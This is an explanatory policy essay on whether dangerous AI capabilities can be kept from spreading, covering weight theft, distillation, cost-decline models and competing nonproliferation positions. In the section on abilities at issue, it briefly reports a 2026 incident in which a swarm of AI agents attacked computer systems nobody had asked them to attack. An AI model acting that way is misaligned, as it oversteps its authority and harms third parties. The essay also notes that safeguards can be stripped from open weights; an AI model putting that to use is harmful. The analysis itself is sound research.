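# Can the spread of dangerous AI capabilities be prevented while frontier AI keeps advancing?

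## The argument that dissemination cannot be prevented

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Cheaper models from other developers can usually do the same things some time later. Dissemination is the spread of a capability from its first developer to people who can use it without that developer's permission. Nonproliferation, a term from nuclear policy, is policy meant to stop or delay that spread. Most of the capabilities that spread are useful, and few people want to stop them. The concern is with a few, such as the ability to help a novice make a pathogen, that could lead to mass deaths if misused. One argument is that these will spread too, whatever governments do, for as long as frontier AI keeps advancing.

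### Why a costly model is cheap to copy

An AI model of this sort is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. To train the model, the developer runs enormous amounts of text, images or other data through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. Training compute is the amount of calculation this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one step of arithmetic. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The most compute-intensive stage alone uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, such as graphics processing units (GPUs), for weeks or months.

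Running a trained model, which engineers call inference, takes far less hardware than training it. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but can then run on a cluster of only a few. The finished model is a file of weights, which for the top open models is about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Serving millions of customers is still expensive, but someone with a single harmful project does not need to do that.

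A developer can keep the file on its own servers and sell access over the internet, which lets it watch for misuse and cut customers off. It can also publish the file for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Bengio and colleagues write that nobody can recall the weights once they are published, and that users can remove the safeguards more easily and run the model where nobody is monitoring it.

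AI capabilities can also spread without publication. A thief can copy a model's weights, or a rival can train a new model to the same level once chips and methods have improved. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, works even when the stronger model's weights stay secret. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Because distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, it helps followers catch up but does not by itself advance the frontier.

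### The abilities at issue

One of three abilities that come up repeatedly in this debate is helping people make biological weapons. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make these weapons. Bengio and colleagues add that it remains hard to judge how much material barriers still hold novices back.

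Cyberattack is another dangerous capability. In a competition described in the same report, an AI agent, a model set up to pursue a task with little supervision, found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Later, in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026, a swarm of agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

Unlike the other capabilities, automated AI research kills nobody directly. Barnett still counts a model that can do it as "catastrophically dangerous" because it could substantially help to build a directly harmful successor. This ability has improved quickly. Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writes that four years earlier models could hardly produce one sensible line of code, and that they now write most of the code at the big AI developers. Automated research also aids dissemination, because a model that finds more efficient training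 methods makes every later model cheaper to train, and it can find them through inference alone, without another giant training run.

### Five premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Some level of AI capability would let a small group, or one person, do catastrophic harm.
2. Frontier developers will reach that level.
3. Once they have reached it, the cost of matching them falls.
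4. Barriers such as secrecy and export controls delay others and do not stop them.
5. When the delay ends, defences will not be ready.

The argument's conclusion is that, as long as frontier AI keeps advancing, small groups will gain the means to cause catastrophic harm without there being an adequate defence, and that policy on dissemination can only change when this happens. Versions of this argument are common. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes the judgement that containment becomes infeasible once dangerous capabilities spread.

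The frontier's advance and the fall in cost have a common root, which Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out as a small formal model. Let *i* be the money a developer spends on training compute and *p* the performance of the resulting model. Hardware turns dollars into operations at a rate given by a function *f*ₕ, and algorithms turn operations into performance through a function *f*ₐ, so that

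*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)).

Both functions improve over time. As they do, performance rises for a given level of spending, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect, and the spending needed for a given level of performance falls, which they call the access effect. The improvements that let the biggest spender reach a new ability first will later make it affordable for a mid-sized company, and eventually for an individual. Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, which fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

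The simple version of the model gives good reason to expect dissemination, but it predicts the speed poorly because it rests on three false assumptions: that everyone spends a constant amount, that everyone shares equally in new methods, and that nobody uses a model they did not train. Leading developers have raised their spending much faster than others and keep their best methods to themselves, which lengthens their lead and slows dissemination. Published or stolen weights speed it up by letting everyone else avoid the cost of training entirely.

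It also cannot show when AI capabilities will reach the dangerous level. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, rests partly on the observation that the field has no reliable way to predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities. The second premise is therefore a forecast, though a likely one if progress continues at roughly its recent pace.

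The conclusion seems to need all five premises. If the first is false, because making and releasing a pathogen takes materials and manual skill that no model can supply, capable AI could spread everywhere and the harm would stay closer to the scale of ordinary crime. If frontier developers never reach the dangerous level, because progress stalls or governments halt it, there will be no dangerous capabilities to spread.

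Nuclear weapons have stayed hard to make, whereas the cost of matching frontier AI models falls over time. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner illustrates the difference by imagining that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up scrutinising anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Toner argues that AI is following this pattern.

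Falling costs would not matter if some barrier held permanently, because a person who can get neither chips nor weights cannot use a cheaper method. If defences were ready in time, attackers would have the ability but gain little from it.

The claim that dangerous abilities will spread follows from just three of the premises, which are the frontier's advance, the fall in cost and the weakness of barriers. The premises about harm and defence are needed only for the further claim that the spread will be a disaster nobody can avert, so a person can accept the first claim and reject the second. The five premises together are also less likely to be true than any one of them. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, taking the earlier ones as true, would be committed to only about a 33% chance that all five hold. That is still an alarming chance of catastrophe, but it is well below the certainty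 that "cannot be prevented" implies.

The argument also rests on an unstated assumption that somebody will try, which few people in the debate dispute. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cites Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that made sarin with limited expertise and released it in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000.

### What "prevent" can mean

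Much of the disagreement comes from the word "prevent", which can mean keeping a capability from spreading forever, for five years, or for six months. The argument is strongest against permanent prevention, because computing gets cheaper every year. It is much weaker against a delay of a year or two, which is roughly what companies' ordinary reluctance to publish their best models already produces in some cases. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in the field, found that a single gaming GPU costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier on standard tests, though the lag in practical use may be somewhat longer.

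It also matters whom the policy is supposed to stop. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) distinguishes three groups that might build a forbidden model: covert state projects, established companies that mostly obey the law, and rogue academics or other researchers with few resources. For dissemination, the list must also include people who could never build such a model but need only run it, above all terrorist groups.

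States are the hardest to stop from acquiring dangerous AI capabilities. Hendrycks and colleagues call security against a superpower's spies implausible. They argue that closing every avenue of espionage could take years of extreme effort and would mean driving out much of the workforce, since a double-digit percentage of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals. Companies are easier to stop if they are subject to the relevant law, but a foreign competitor that chooses to publish its weights may not be.

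Small groups are the weakest of these actors, but they are still hard to stop because they depend on what others release or leak. One capable company that publishes its models is enough to supply them all. A government that steals a model, however, has its own reasons to keep it from terrorists. A rival state could therefore steal a model without a cult getting it, at least for a while, so evidence that spies can steal models does not establish whether terrorists will get them.

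### The main positions

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They propose three kinds of nonproliferation measures. Compute security means tracking high-end chips and stopping smugglers through licences, inspections and chips that report their own location. Information security means protecting weights and research ideas from theft and leaks, and internationally banning the publication of weights for models as capable as an expert virologist. AI security means safeguarding the models that companies offer to the public by training them to refuse dangerous requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and checking customers' identities. Together, these measures address building a dangerous model, obtaining someone else's, and misusing one that is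 on sale. Hendrycks and colleagues expect each layer of protection to fail sometimes, but hope that little will get past all of them. They have less confidence in defence, because cures lag behind new pathogens and power and water systems often run unpatched software for years.

Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, agrees that AI could make mass-casualty attacks much easier, that some people will attempt them and that present defences are inadequate. But she rejects the inference that only strict nonproliferation can manage the risk. Making a pathogen takes a fixed level of capability, and the cost of reaching a fixed level keeps falling, so a lasting regime would have to grow steadily more intrusive while becoming less effective. She would put the main effort into defences, built during what she calls an adaptation buffer, the time between a clear forecast of a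 dangerous capability and its wide availability. She welcomes modest delays because they lengthen the buffer. She reads Hendrycks and his co-authors as wanting to deny access indefinitely, which is not quite fair, since they describe nonproliferation as "not a permanent solution" that gives society time to become more resilient. The two sides are closer than Toner's title suggests, and differ mostly over how much control is justified to gain a delay.

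Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that governments should act before training, because a finished model is hard to contain. Ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many chips, and a government could probably never prove to a rival that it had deleted them all. *The Closing Window* proposes that governments act now, chiefly by tracking chips, so that they could still impose a halt later. It does not call for an immediate halt. The proposal accepts most of the argument but tries to make the second premise false, by stopping developers before they reach the dangerous level. Hendrycks and colleagues think voluntary restraint of this kind would fail, because militaries want exactly the capabilities that would trigger the restraint, and because a treaty without verification would leave each side fearing the other's secret work. Barnett answers that restraint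 would have to include international verification, which major powers may refuse.

Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to slow the frontier without stopping it. The reason given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two to make models safe before they reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. Under the plan, outside evaluators would work inside the companies, and democracies would then coordinate with each other and later with their rivals. Anthropic sells frontier models, so Amodei has an obvious interest in the frontier's continuing to move, though slowing down would also hurt the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a full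 pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly for fear that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

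## Dangers tied to a fixed level and dangers tied to the frontier

Toner's objection to nonproliferation rests on a distinction between two kinds of policy target. A frontier target concerns whichever models are most capable at the time. For example, a government might want to track how fast the best models are improving or limit how many companies can build them. A fixed-capability target concerns one level of ability, which stays the same as the frontier advances. Toner's examples are helping a novice hack the American power grid or engineer smallpox in a garage.

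A control can work against dangers tied to the frontier and fail against dangers tied to a fixed level. As Toner points out, export controls on chips will not stop somebody from stacking eight GPUs in a basement, but they could reduce the number of players able to assemble the hundreds of thousands of chips in a world-class cluster. Eight GPUs are too few to train the best model in the world, but they may be enough for someone who only wants what the best model could do a few years ago.

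*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models a regulator would have to watch under a fixed threshold and under one that moves with the frontier. The European Union's AI Act sets a fixed threshold, placing extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Kumar and Manning extrapolated the growth in total training compute and how it is divided between large and small models. They estimated that 23 models had passed the threshold by the end of 2024 and that 165 would have done so by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. They then counted only the models trained with compute within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. The median forecast was 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend, though the interval ran from about 6 to 35. So an agency that watches only the frontier can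 stay roughly the same size, while one that watches every model above a fixed threshold has to keep growing. Tracking a fixed capability is harder than these counts suggest, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with models that fall below the compute threshold.

### One efficiency gain, two effects

The access effect and the performance effect, which Pilz, Heim and Brown drew from their model, both come from the same improvement in chips and algorithms. In a made-up example, capability X takes 1,000 units of effective compute, meaning operations weighted by the quality of the algorithms that use them, and a more dangerous capability Y takes 100,000. At the start, $1 million buys one unit. At each step, better chips and algorithms together let a dollar buy ten times as much effective compute, while everyone's budget stays the same.

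| Step | Cost of X | Large developer ($1 billion) | Mid-sized company ($10 million) | Small group ($100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | 1,000 units (X) | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1 | $100 million | 10,000 (X) | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | $10 million | 100,000 (X, Y) | 1,000 (X) | 10 |
| 3 | $1 million | 1,000,000 (X, Y) | 10,000 (X) | 100 |
| 4 | $100,000 | 10,000,000 (X, Y) | 100,000 (X, Y) | 1,000 (X) |

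The falling cost of X is the access effect, and the rising figures under each budget are the performance effect. By step 4 everyone has X, so a policy of confining X to the large developer has failed. But the large developer still has 10,000 times as much effective compute as the small group, as it did at the start, and it reached Y first. A capability can therefore spread to everyone while the leader keeps its lead. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, add that the leader may already have a more dangerous capability by the time a smaller company gets the first one, as happens here at step 2.

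Real budgets do not stay constant, and the leaders' have grown fastest. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates how much training compute contributed to the scores of 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on a broad knowledge test. At the frontier, compute explained 80–90% of performance, and the top models' compute grew roughly 5,000-fold. The compute needed for a fixed, fairly low score fell by a factor of 50 among the major developers, and by nearly 8,000 when small developers were included. These findings match both halves of the table, with heavy spending driving progress at the frontier and better technique reducing the compute needed to reach a fixed level.

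The table also makes the doubtful assumption that an efficiency gain helps every budget in the same proportion. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and with the older design it replaced. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023, they attributed 88% of the gains they could account for (on a logarithmic scale) to two changes that help larger training runs more. This is a long extrapolation, since their largest model had only about 29 million parameters. If it is right, small groups have gained less from better algorithms than the usual estimates imply, though they have also had other help, including distillation from stronger models.

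### Do cheap models converge on the best ones?

The gap in what the models can do might close, even though the gap in compute in the table never does. Pilz and colleagues noted that performance on some tasks has a ceiling. Software for reading handwritten digits has been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, and another thousandfold increase in compute would hardly improve it. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that something similar holds for language models in general. They call a model "meek" if it is built or run on a small fixed budget.

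Their argument starts from loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Loss falls as training compute *C* rises, with diminishing returns:

*L*(*C*) = *AC*⁻ᵅ + *L*₀

Here *A* and α are constants fitted to past training runs, and *L*₀ is a floor that no amount of compute can get below. Both developers start with compute *C*₀. Hardware improves by a factor *g*ₕ each year and algorithms by a factor *g*ₐ, and both developers benefit. Only the leader also multiplies its spending, by *g*ᵢ a year. After *t* years the meek model's loss exceeds the leader's by

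*A*[(*g*ₐ*g*ₕ)ᵗ*C*₀]⁻ᵅ − *A*[(*g*ₐ*g*ₕ*g*ᵢ)ᵗ*C*₀]⁻ᵅ.

The second term shrinks faster at first, so the gap opens. Later the second term is close to zero and can barely shrink further, while the first keeps shrinking, so the gap closes. Gundlach and colleagues use *g*ₕ = 1.4, *g*ₐ = 2.8, *g*ᵢ = 3.57 and α = 0.155. Hardware and algorithms together then make a dollar go 3.9 times as far each year, so one step of the table above would take about 20 months. With a starting budget of $1,000, these values give a gap that peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years, then falls to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. With an older estimate of α, 0.057, the gap peaks after around ten years.

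The gap closes sooner for people who only want to run a model, which is the case that matters for terrorist groups. Under the assumptions in *Meek Models*, a tenfold cut in running costs lets a user run a model ten times larger, which corresponds to one trained with a hundred times the compute. Eventually the user can afford to run the best existing model, if somebody has made it or an equivalent available.

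The evidence for convergence is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gap to the best test score shrank quickly among commercial models within a narrow price range. When they compared models by training budget, they had to use model size as a stand-in, and the gap looked constant or even growing. They call that result inconclusive. They expect convergence mainly because a fixed body of human text contains only so much to learn, and they are unsure whether it would hold for models that learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves. This is a serious limitation because such models could go well beyond what any human has written.

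A further weakness is that loss is an odd thing to care about. Nobody is harmed by a difference of 0.09 in predicting text. In a follow-up, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, ask which measures of performance converge and which do not. All three authors of *Meek Models* are among them. Let *P*(*C*) be performance as a function of effective compute, and let the leader's compute grow by a factor *b* each year and the follower's by a smaller factor *a*, with both above 1. A measure is meek if, for every such pair and every starting point,

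lim (*t* → ∞) [*P*(*b*ᵗ*C*₀) − *P*(*a*ᵗ*C*₀)] = 0.

If the difference does not go to zero, the measure is "mighty". The definition assumes that performance is a smooth function of compute and that more compute never makes it worse. Any measure with an upper limit is then meek, because both developers' performance approaches that limit. A measure without one is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log *C*, which is extremely slow. (The proof also needs a technical condition on how steadily the measure grows.) When compute grows exponentially, log *C* grows linearly, so the difference between developers with different growth rates keeps widening. With log log *C*, the difference is a constant, log(log *b* / log *a*), and with any slower-growing measure it goes to zero.

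The result depends heavily on how one measures the same ability. The share of questions a model gets right is a meek measure because it cannot exceed 100%, while the number of nines in its reliability (99%, 99.9% and so on) is a mighty one because it has no limit. In chess, a cheap smartphone already beats any human, so extra computing power adds almost nothing to its win rate against people. For a game without draws, though, playing strength on an open-ended scale could keep rising indefinitely.

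Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with the research group METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. They assume that the frontier's horizon doubles every seven months from the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, and that a developer on a fixed budget follows the same path at 0.55 times the speed. The 0.55 is log *a* / log *b*, where *a* is the product of the yearly growth factors for hardware (1.36) and algorithms (2.8), and *b* is *a* multiplied by the growth factor for the leader's spending (3.0). Their published constants give the following values.

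| Years after GPT-4 | Frontier horizon | Fixed-budget horizon | Frontier success on one-hour tasks | Fixed-budget success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.5 hours | 42 minutes | 75% | 42% |
| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 96% | 69% |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | more than 99.9% | 97% |

These figures are stylised and not a forecast. After ten years the two developers are nearly equal at one-hour tasks, but the leader can manage tasks about 200 times longer than the fixed-budget developer can. The fixed-budget developer is 4.5 years behind by then, compared with 2.3 years at the halfway point. Scores can therefore converge while the time lag grows. The actual lag may be much shorter than one calculated for a developer working alone, because followers can also download or copy models.

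### Four cases

Helping a novice make a known pathogen is the clearest example of a fixed-capability danger, because the pathogen does not get harder to make as AI improves. Reaching the point where a model can guide a novice through the key steps matters much more than any improvement after that, and Fogelson and colleagues give this as a case where the meek result applies. A lead at the frontier does not keep the ability scarce, and frontier developers may not even be the first to reach it. Pilz and colleagues point out that specialised biological tools like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, could help with weapons, and that AlphaFold took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what the language model GPT-3 used in the same year. Designing a new pathogen that gets past existing vaccines is more open-ended, so improvements in models might keep adding to the danger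 for longer.

Finding software flaws is harder to classify. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and gave a limited group of companies access to find and fix flaws in important software. Stanislav Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, reports that small, cheap open-weight models recovered much of the same analysis of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Fort's company, AISLE, has an interest in his conclusion that the advantage lies in the system built around a model and not in the model itself. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* stresses that the test also did not show that a cheap model could find the same flaws when pointed at a large body of code. Explaining a known flaw is probably a fixed capability that has already spread. Finding a new one is closer to a frontier capability, because defenders are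 searching the same code and can fix whatever they find, so attackers need increasingly capable models to find what remains. However, the capability needed to attack a water system that has gone unpatched for years does not rise in this way.

Military advantage between states depends mostly on the frontier, because a state has to be better than its opponent. Fogelson and colleagues call such measures positional. Whoever ranks first wins, even by a tiny margin, so two states could score almost the same on every test and one could still win consistently. Some military uses of AI, however, need only a fixed level of ability. In a paper on international security, OpenAI separates narrow uses, such as image recognition and the last phase of targeting, from general systems that plan, reason and coordinate, though it adds that the boundary is blurring. A drone that can reliably recognise a tank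 has most of what it needs, and that ability will spread like any other fixed one.

A state's lead can be measured in several ways. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a leading and a following country, separates the capability gap from two measures in time. Calendar lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level, and catch-up time is how long the leader could stop and still be ahead. The two can differ greatly. The fixed-budget developer in the table above is 4.5 years behind at year ten, but it would need another 8.2 years to catch up if the leader stopped, because it advances more slowly. Leaks shorten the catch-up time. In the model, the follower does its own research and also closes a fraction δ of the gap each month by absorbing the leader's methods. If the leader's research advances at a steady speed *v* and the follower's at *u*, the gap settles at (*v*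 − *u*)/δ. A faster leader therefore keeps a bigger lead even while its methods leak, but it has to keep advancing to do so.

Automated AI research is partly a danger tied to a fixed level and partly one tied to the frontier. Doing the work of a competent researcher is a fixed level of ability, and it will get cheaper. But how much a group gains from it may depend on the group's chips. The usual way of measuring algorithmic progress treats capability as the product of algorithms and training compute, which implies that a better algorithm helps everyone in proportion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms raise capability only if there is enough training compute to use them. An automated researcher would then do little for a group without a large cluster. It could still look for methods suited to small training runs,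 as academic laboratories already do to some extent, so scarce chips are a weaker barrier here than they first appear. Even so, a leader could run far more copies of the same automated researcher and keep the results to itself.

Toner excludes the danger that people lose control of AI systems from her argument, and treats it separately from misuse. That seems right for the first uncontrollable system, which a frontier developer would probably build, but less right for later ones. If models become uncontrollable at a certain level of ability, reaching that level also gets cheaper over time. Pilz and colleagues warn that even if the leading developers recognised the problem and held back, someone else would eventually be able to afford to build such a model.

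### When the defender has the better model

The distinction is least clear when defenders can use a newer model to counter an attacker's older one. It might then not matter that everyone has capability X, as long as defenders always have a more advanced model. The danger would depend on the gap between the models rather than on a fixed level of capability, so the sensible policy would be to protect the frontier's lead. Toner thinks this argument works to some extent in some cases, but she treats it as one way to use the adaptation buffer, not as a reason to aim for nonproliferation.

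Whether a restriction helps can depend on whether one looks at the gap between actors' capabilities or at the level of those capabilities. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a mathematical model of open-weight release, makes this point about the "capability moat", its term for the difference between what a privileged actor and a poorly resourced one can do. Publishing a model's weights can shrink the moat while increasing what both can do. Someone worried about a rival's relative position and someone worried about a cult with a pathogen could reasonably disagree about the same release.

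Some parts of an attack have no natural upper limit either. Fogelson and colleagues mention the number of targets, the speed of the attack and the ability to adapt to active defenders. A small group might reach the fixed level of capability needed to break into one hospital's computers but lack the chips to break into a thousand at once. The amount of harm it could do would depend partly on the frontier, even though its ability to do some harm would not.

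How much a better model helps defenders depends on the domain. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) argue in *The Next Mythos Moments* that, with Mythos, a few weeks' head start may have been enough for defenders because the companies in charge of the software could patch it themselves. Biology is much less favourable to defenders. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Even if it did, people would still have to test the drug, manufacture it and get it to patients, which takes far longer than updating software.

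## How fast the cost of a given capability falls

The time defenders have depends partly on how quickly a dangerous capability gets cheaper. Any capability has two costs, training a model to the required level and running it for each use. A group that downloads or steals the weights, or buys access online, pays only the second, which is often low. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) cites research in which language models produced working software exploits for about $24 each.

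The cost of training a model to a given capability and the cost of running it can move in opposite directions. Reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer, can reach a given score after a smaller training run because they do more work on each question. Scher compares two open-weight Qwen models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute, but it was more expensive to run because it used many more tokens (words or parts of words) at about the same cost per token.

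### From a billion dollars to a million

Let *C*₀ now be what the training compute costs when a model first reaches some capability, and let *g*ₐ and *g*ₕ again be the yearly factors by which algorithms and hardware improve. After *t* years the training cost is

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ / (*g*ₐ*g*ₕ)ᵗ,

so the time it takes to fall to some lower cost *C*₁ is

*t* = ln(*C*₀/*C*₁) / ln(*g*ₐ*g*ₕ).

"Algorithms" is a loose label here. It covers everything that lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute, including better training data.

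Suppose the first model costs $1 billion and hardware improves 1.41-fold a year, doubling every two years. If algorithms improve 3-fold a year, the cost falls by a factor of 4.23 each year and reaches $1 million after about 4.8 years. If they improve 60-fold a year, it takes about 1.6 years.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly gain with hardware | Years to $1 million | Years to $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
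| none | 1.41× | 20.1 | 26.8 |
| 2× | 2.82× | 6.7 | 8.9 |
| 3× | 4.23× | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| 10× | 14.1× | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 20× | 28.2× | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 60× | 84.6× | 1.6 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the uncertainty is in *g*ₐ, and the result is not very sensitive to the other two inputs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the hardware gain at about 1.3-fold a year, which would lengthen the 4.8 years to 5.1. Starting from $10 billion would add 1.6 years at the slow rate and six months at the fast one.

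The formula counts only the compute for one successful training run, but a small group would also have to pay for staff, data and failed attempts. It also assumes that the yearly gain stays constant and is the same for everyone, and there are reasons to doubt both. Still, the top row shows that the third premise, that the cost of matching the frontier falls, would eventually be true even without algorithmic progress, provided chips kept improving. Hardware alone would make the model a thousand times cheaper in twenty years.

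### Why estimates run from 3-fold to 60-fold

The two ends of this range come from studies that measured different things in different periods. The lower figure is from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). *Algorithmic progress in language models* covers models released between 2012 and 2023, and relates how well each one predicts text to its size, amount of training data and date. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which is roughly a 3-fold fall each year. This estimate covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and excludes post-training, in which developers teach it to follow instructions and reason through problems. The 95% interval on updated data was 1.5-fold to 64-fold, much wider than the usual citation of "3×" suggests.

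Scher used a simpler method on models from 2023 to 2025. He took capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and training compute estimates from Epoch AI. For each of a series of scores, he picked out the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to them to estimate how fast the minimum compute was falling. The median across scores was a 16-fold fall per year. An average weighted by his own judgement of which scores had the best data was 57-fold, which he rounded to 60.

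These results are higher partly because they include gains from post-training. They also measure what Scher calls catch-up, which is how quickly others can reach an existing capability with less compute, rather than how much algorithmic improvements raise the best achievable performance. Catching up can be faster because followers know the goal is achievable, may know how the leader did it, and can train on a stronger model's outputs. Scher includes models trained with such help in his data. That is the right choice for studying dissemination, since followers will use whatever help they can get, but part of the measured speed then depends on someone else having built the stronger model first.

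The 60-fold figure depends heavily on one score, at which the minimum compute appeared to fall about 30,000-fold a year. This is partly because the series started with Grok 3, which used an unusually large amount of compute, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it with far less about a week later, too soon for algorithmic progress to explain the difference. Even without Grok 3, the fall at that score was over 3,000-fold a year. Without that score, the average using Scher's weights is about 25-fold, while the median barely changes. A critic who commented on the post thought the scatter in the results showed that the method was unreliable, and that newer models look better partly because developers tune them to benchmarks. But the critic agreed that 3-fold was too low for catch-up, and forecast a 13-fold fall over the next year in the compute needed for one particular score. Scher's forecast for the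 same score was 20-fold, which is also his overall estimate, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got an estimate between these two, about 6-fold a year. They first compared models of different sizes from the same family to estimate how much extra compute alone improves a model, then attributed the remaining improvement over time to better algorithms. The first step is the weak point because it relied on just 12 models from three generations of Meta's Llama. As a check, they also used a method close to Scher's and got a median of about 10-fold, with individual results from 2-fold to 400-fold.

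Anson Ho reviewed all of these estimates, including those from two papers he co-wrote, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). His rough best guess is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about 10-fold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. There is too little public data on post-training compute to measure that part properly. One of his checks compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much later OpenAI model that used about the same amount of training compute and did far better on a broad knowledge test. This comparison implies a fall of only 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

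For a follower catching up today, a 10-fold to 20-fold fall in cost each year seems most reasonable, which would take the $1 billion model to $1 million in two to three years. Six or seven years would not be very surprising. The cost of training would not be a permanent barrier on either timeline, but the extra years would matter a great deal to anyone building defences.

### Better data or better algorithms?

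A 10-fold yearly gain in efficiency is hard to reconcile with how little the models have changed. Ho points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the later one should be about a million times more efficient. Their designs differ in several ways, but those differences don't obviously explain a gain that large.

Better data probably explains part of this progress. Developers once trained on largely unfiltered web pages. They now filter heavily, choose the mixture of data carefully and generate synthetic text for the tasks they want the model to do well. Ho thinks most of the gain could come from these changes, but he is not sure they can account for that much, because some studies that tried to exclude synthetic data still found fast progress.

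In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach tried to isolate the contribution of algorithms, using results from a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. With the data and the size of the model held fixed, algorithms improved about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, the fall from $1 billion to $1 million would take about eight and a half years. A small competition model may be a poor guide to large ones, but the gap between 1.6-fold and 10-fold suggests that a follower without access to good data would catch up much more slowly than the headline estimates imply.

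### What it costs to use a model

Prices for using AI are public, so there is much more evidence about them. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises an Epoch AI study of five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. For each benchmark, Epoch AI worked out the cheapest way to reach a given score at different times over three years. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell faster for mathematics (16-fold to 19-fold a year) and more slowly for game-based puzzles (7-fold to 10-fold).

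Their main example is GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice test of physics, chemistry and biology. A reasoning model that OpenAI released in January 2025 scored 75% at an average cost of $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop in cost.

That is about 80-fold a year, much faster than the average. Roodman and Bye found that costs fall fastest when a level of performance is new, at about 75-fold a year, and slow to 4.7-fold a year after two years. They suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium before competitors eliminate it. If the decline in training costs slows in a similar way, a formula with a constant yearly gain will overestimate how much they fall in later years. Even at 4.7-fold a year, a cost falls a thousandfold in about four and a half years.

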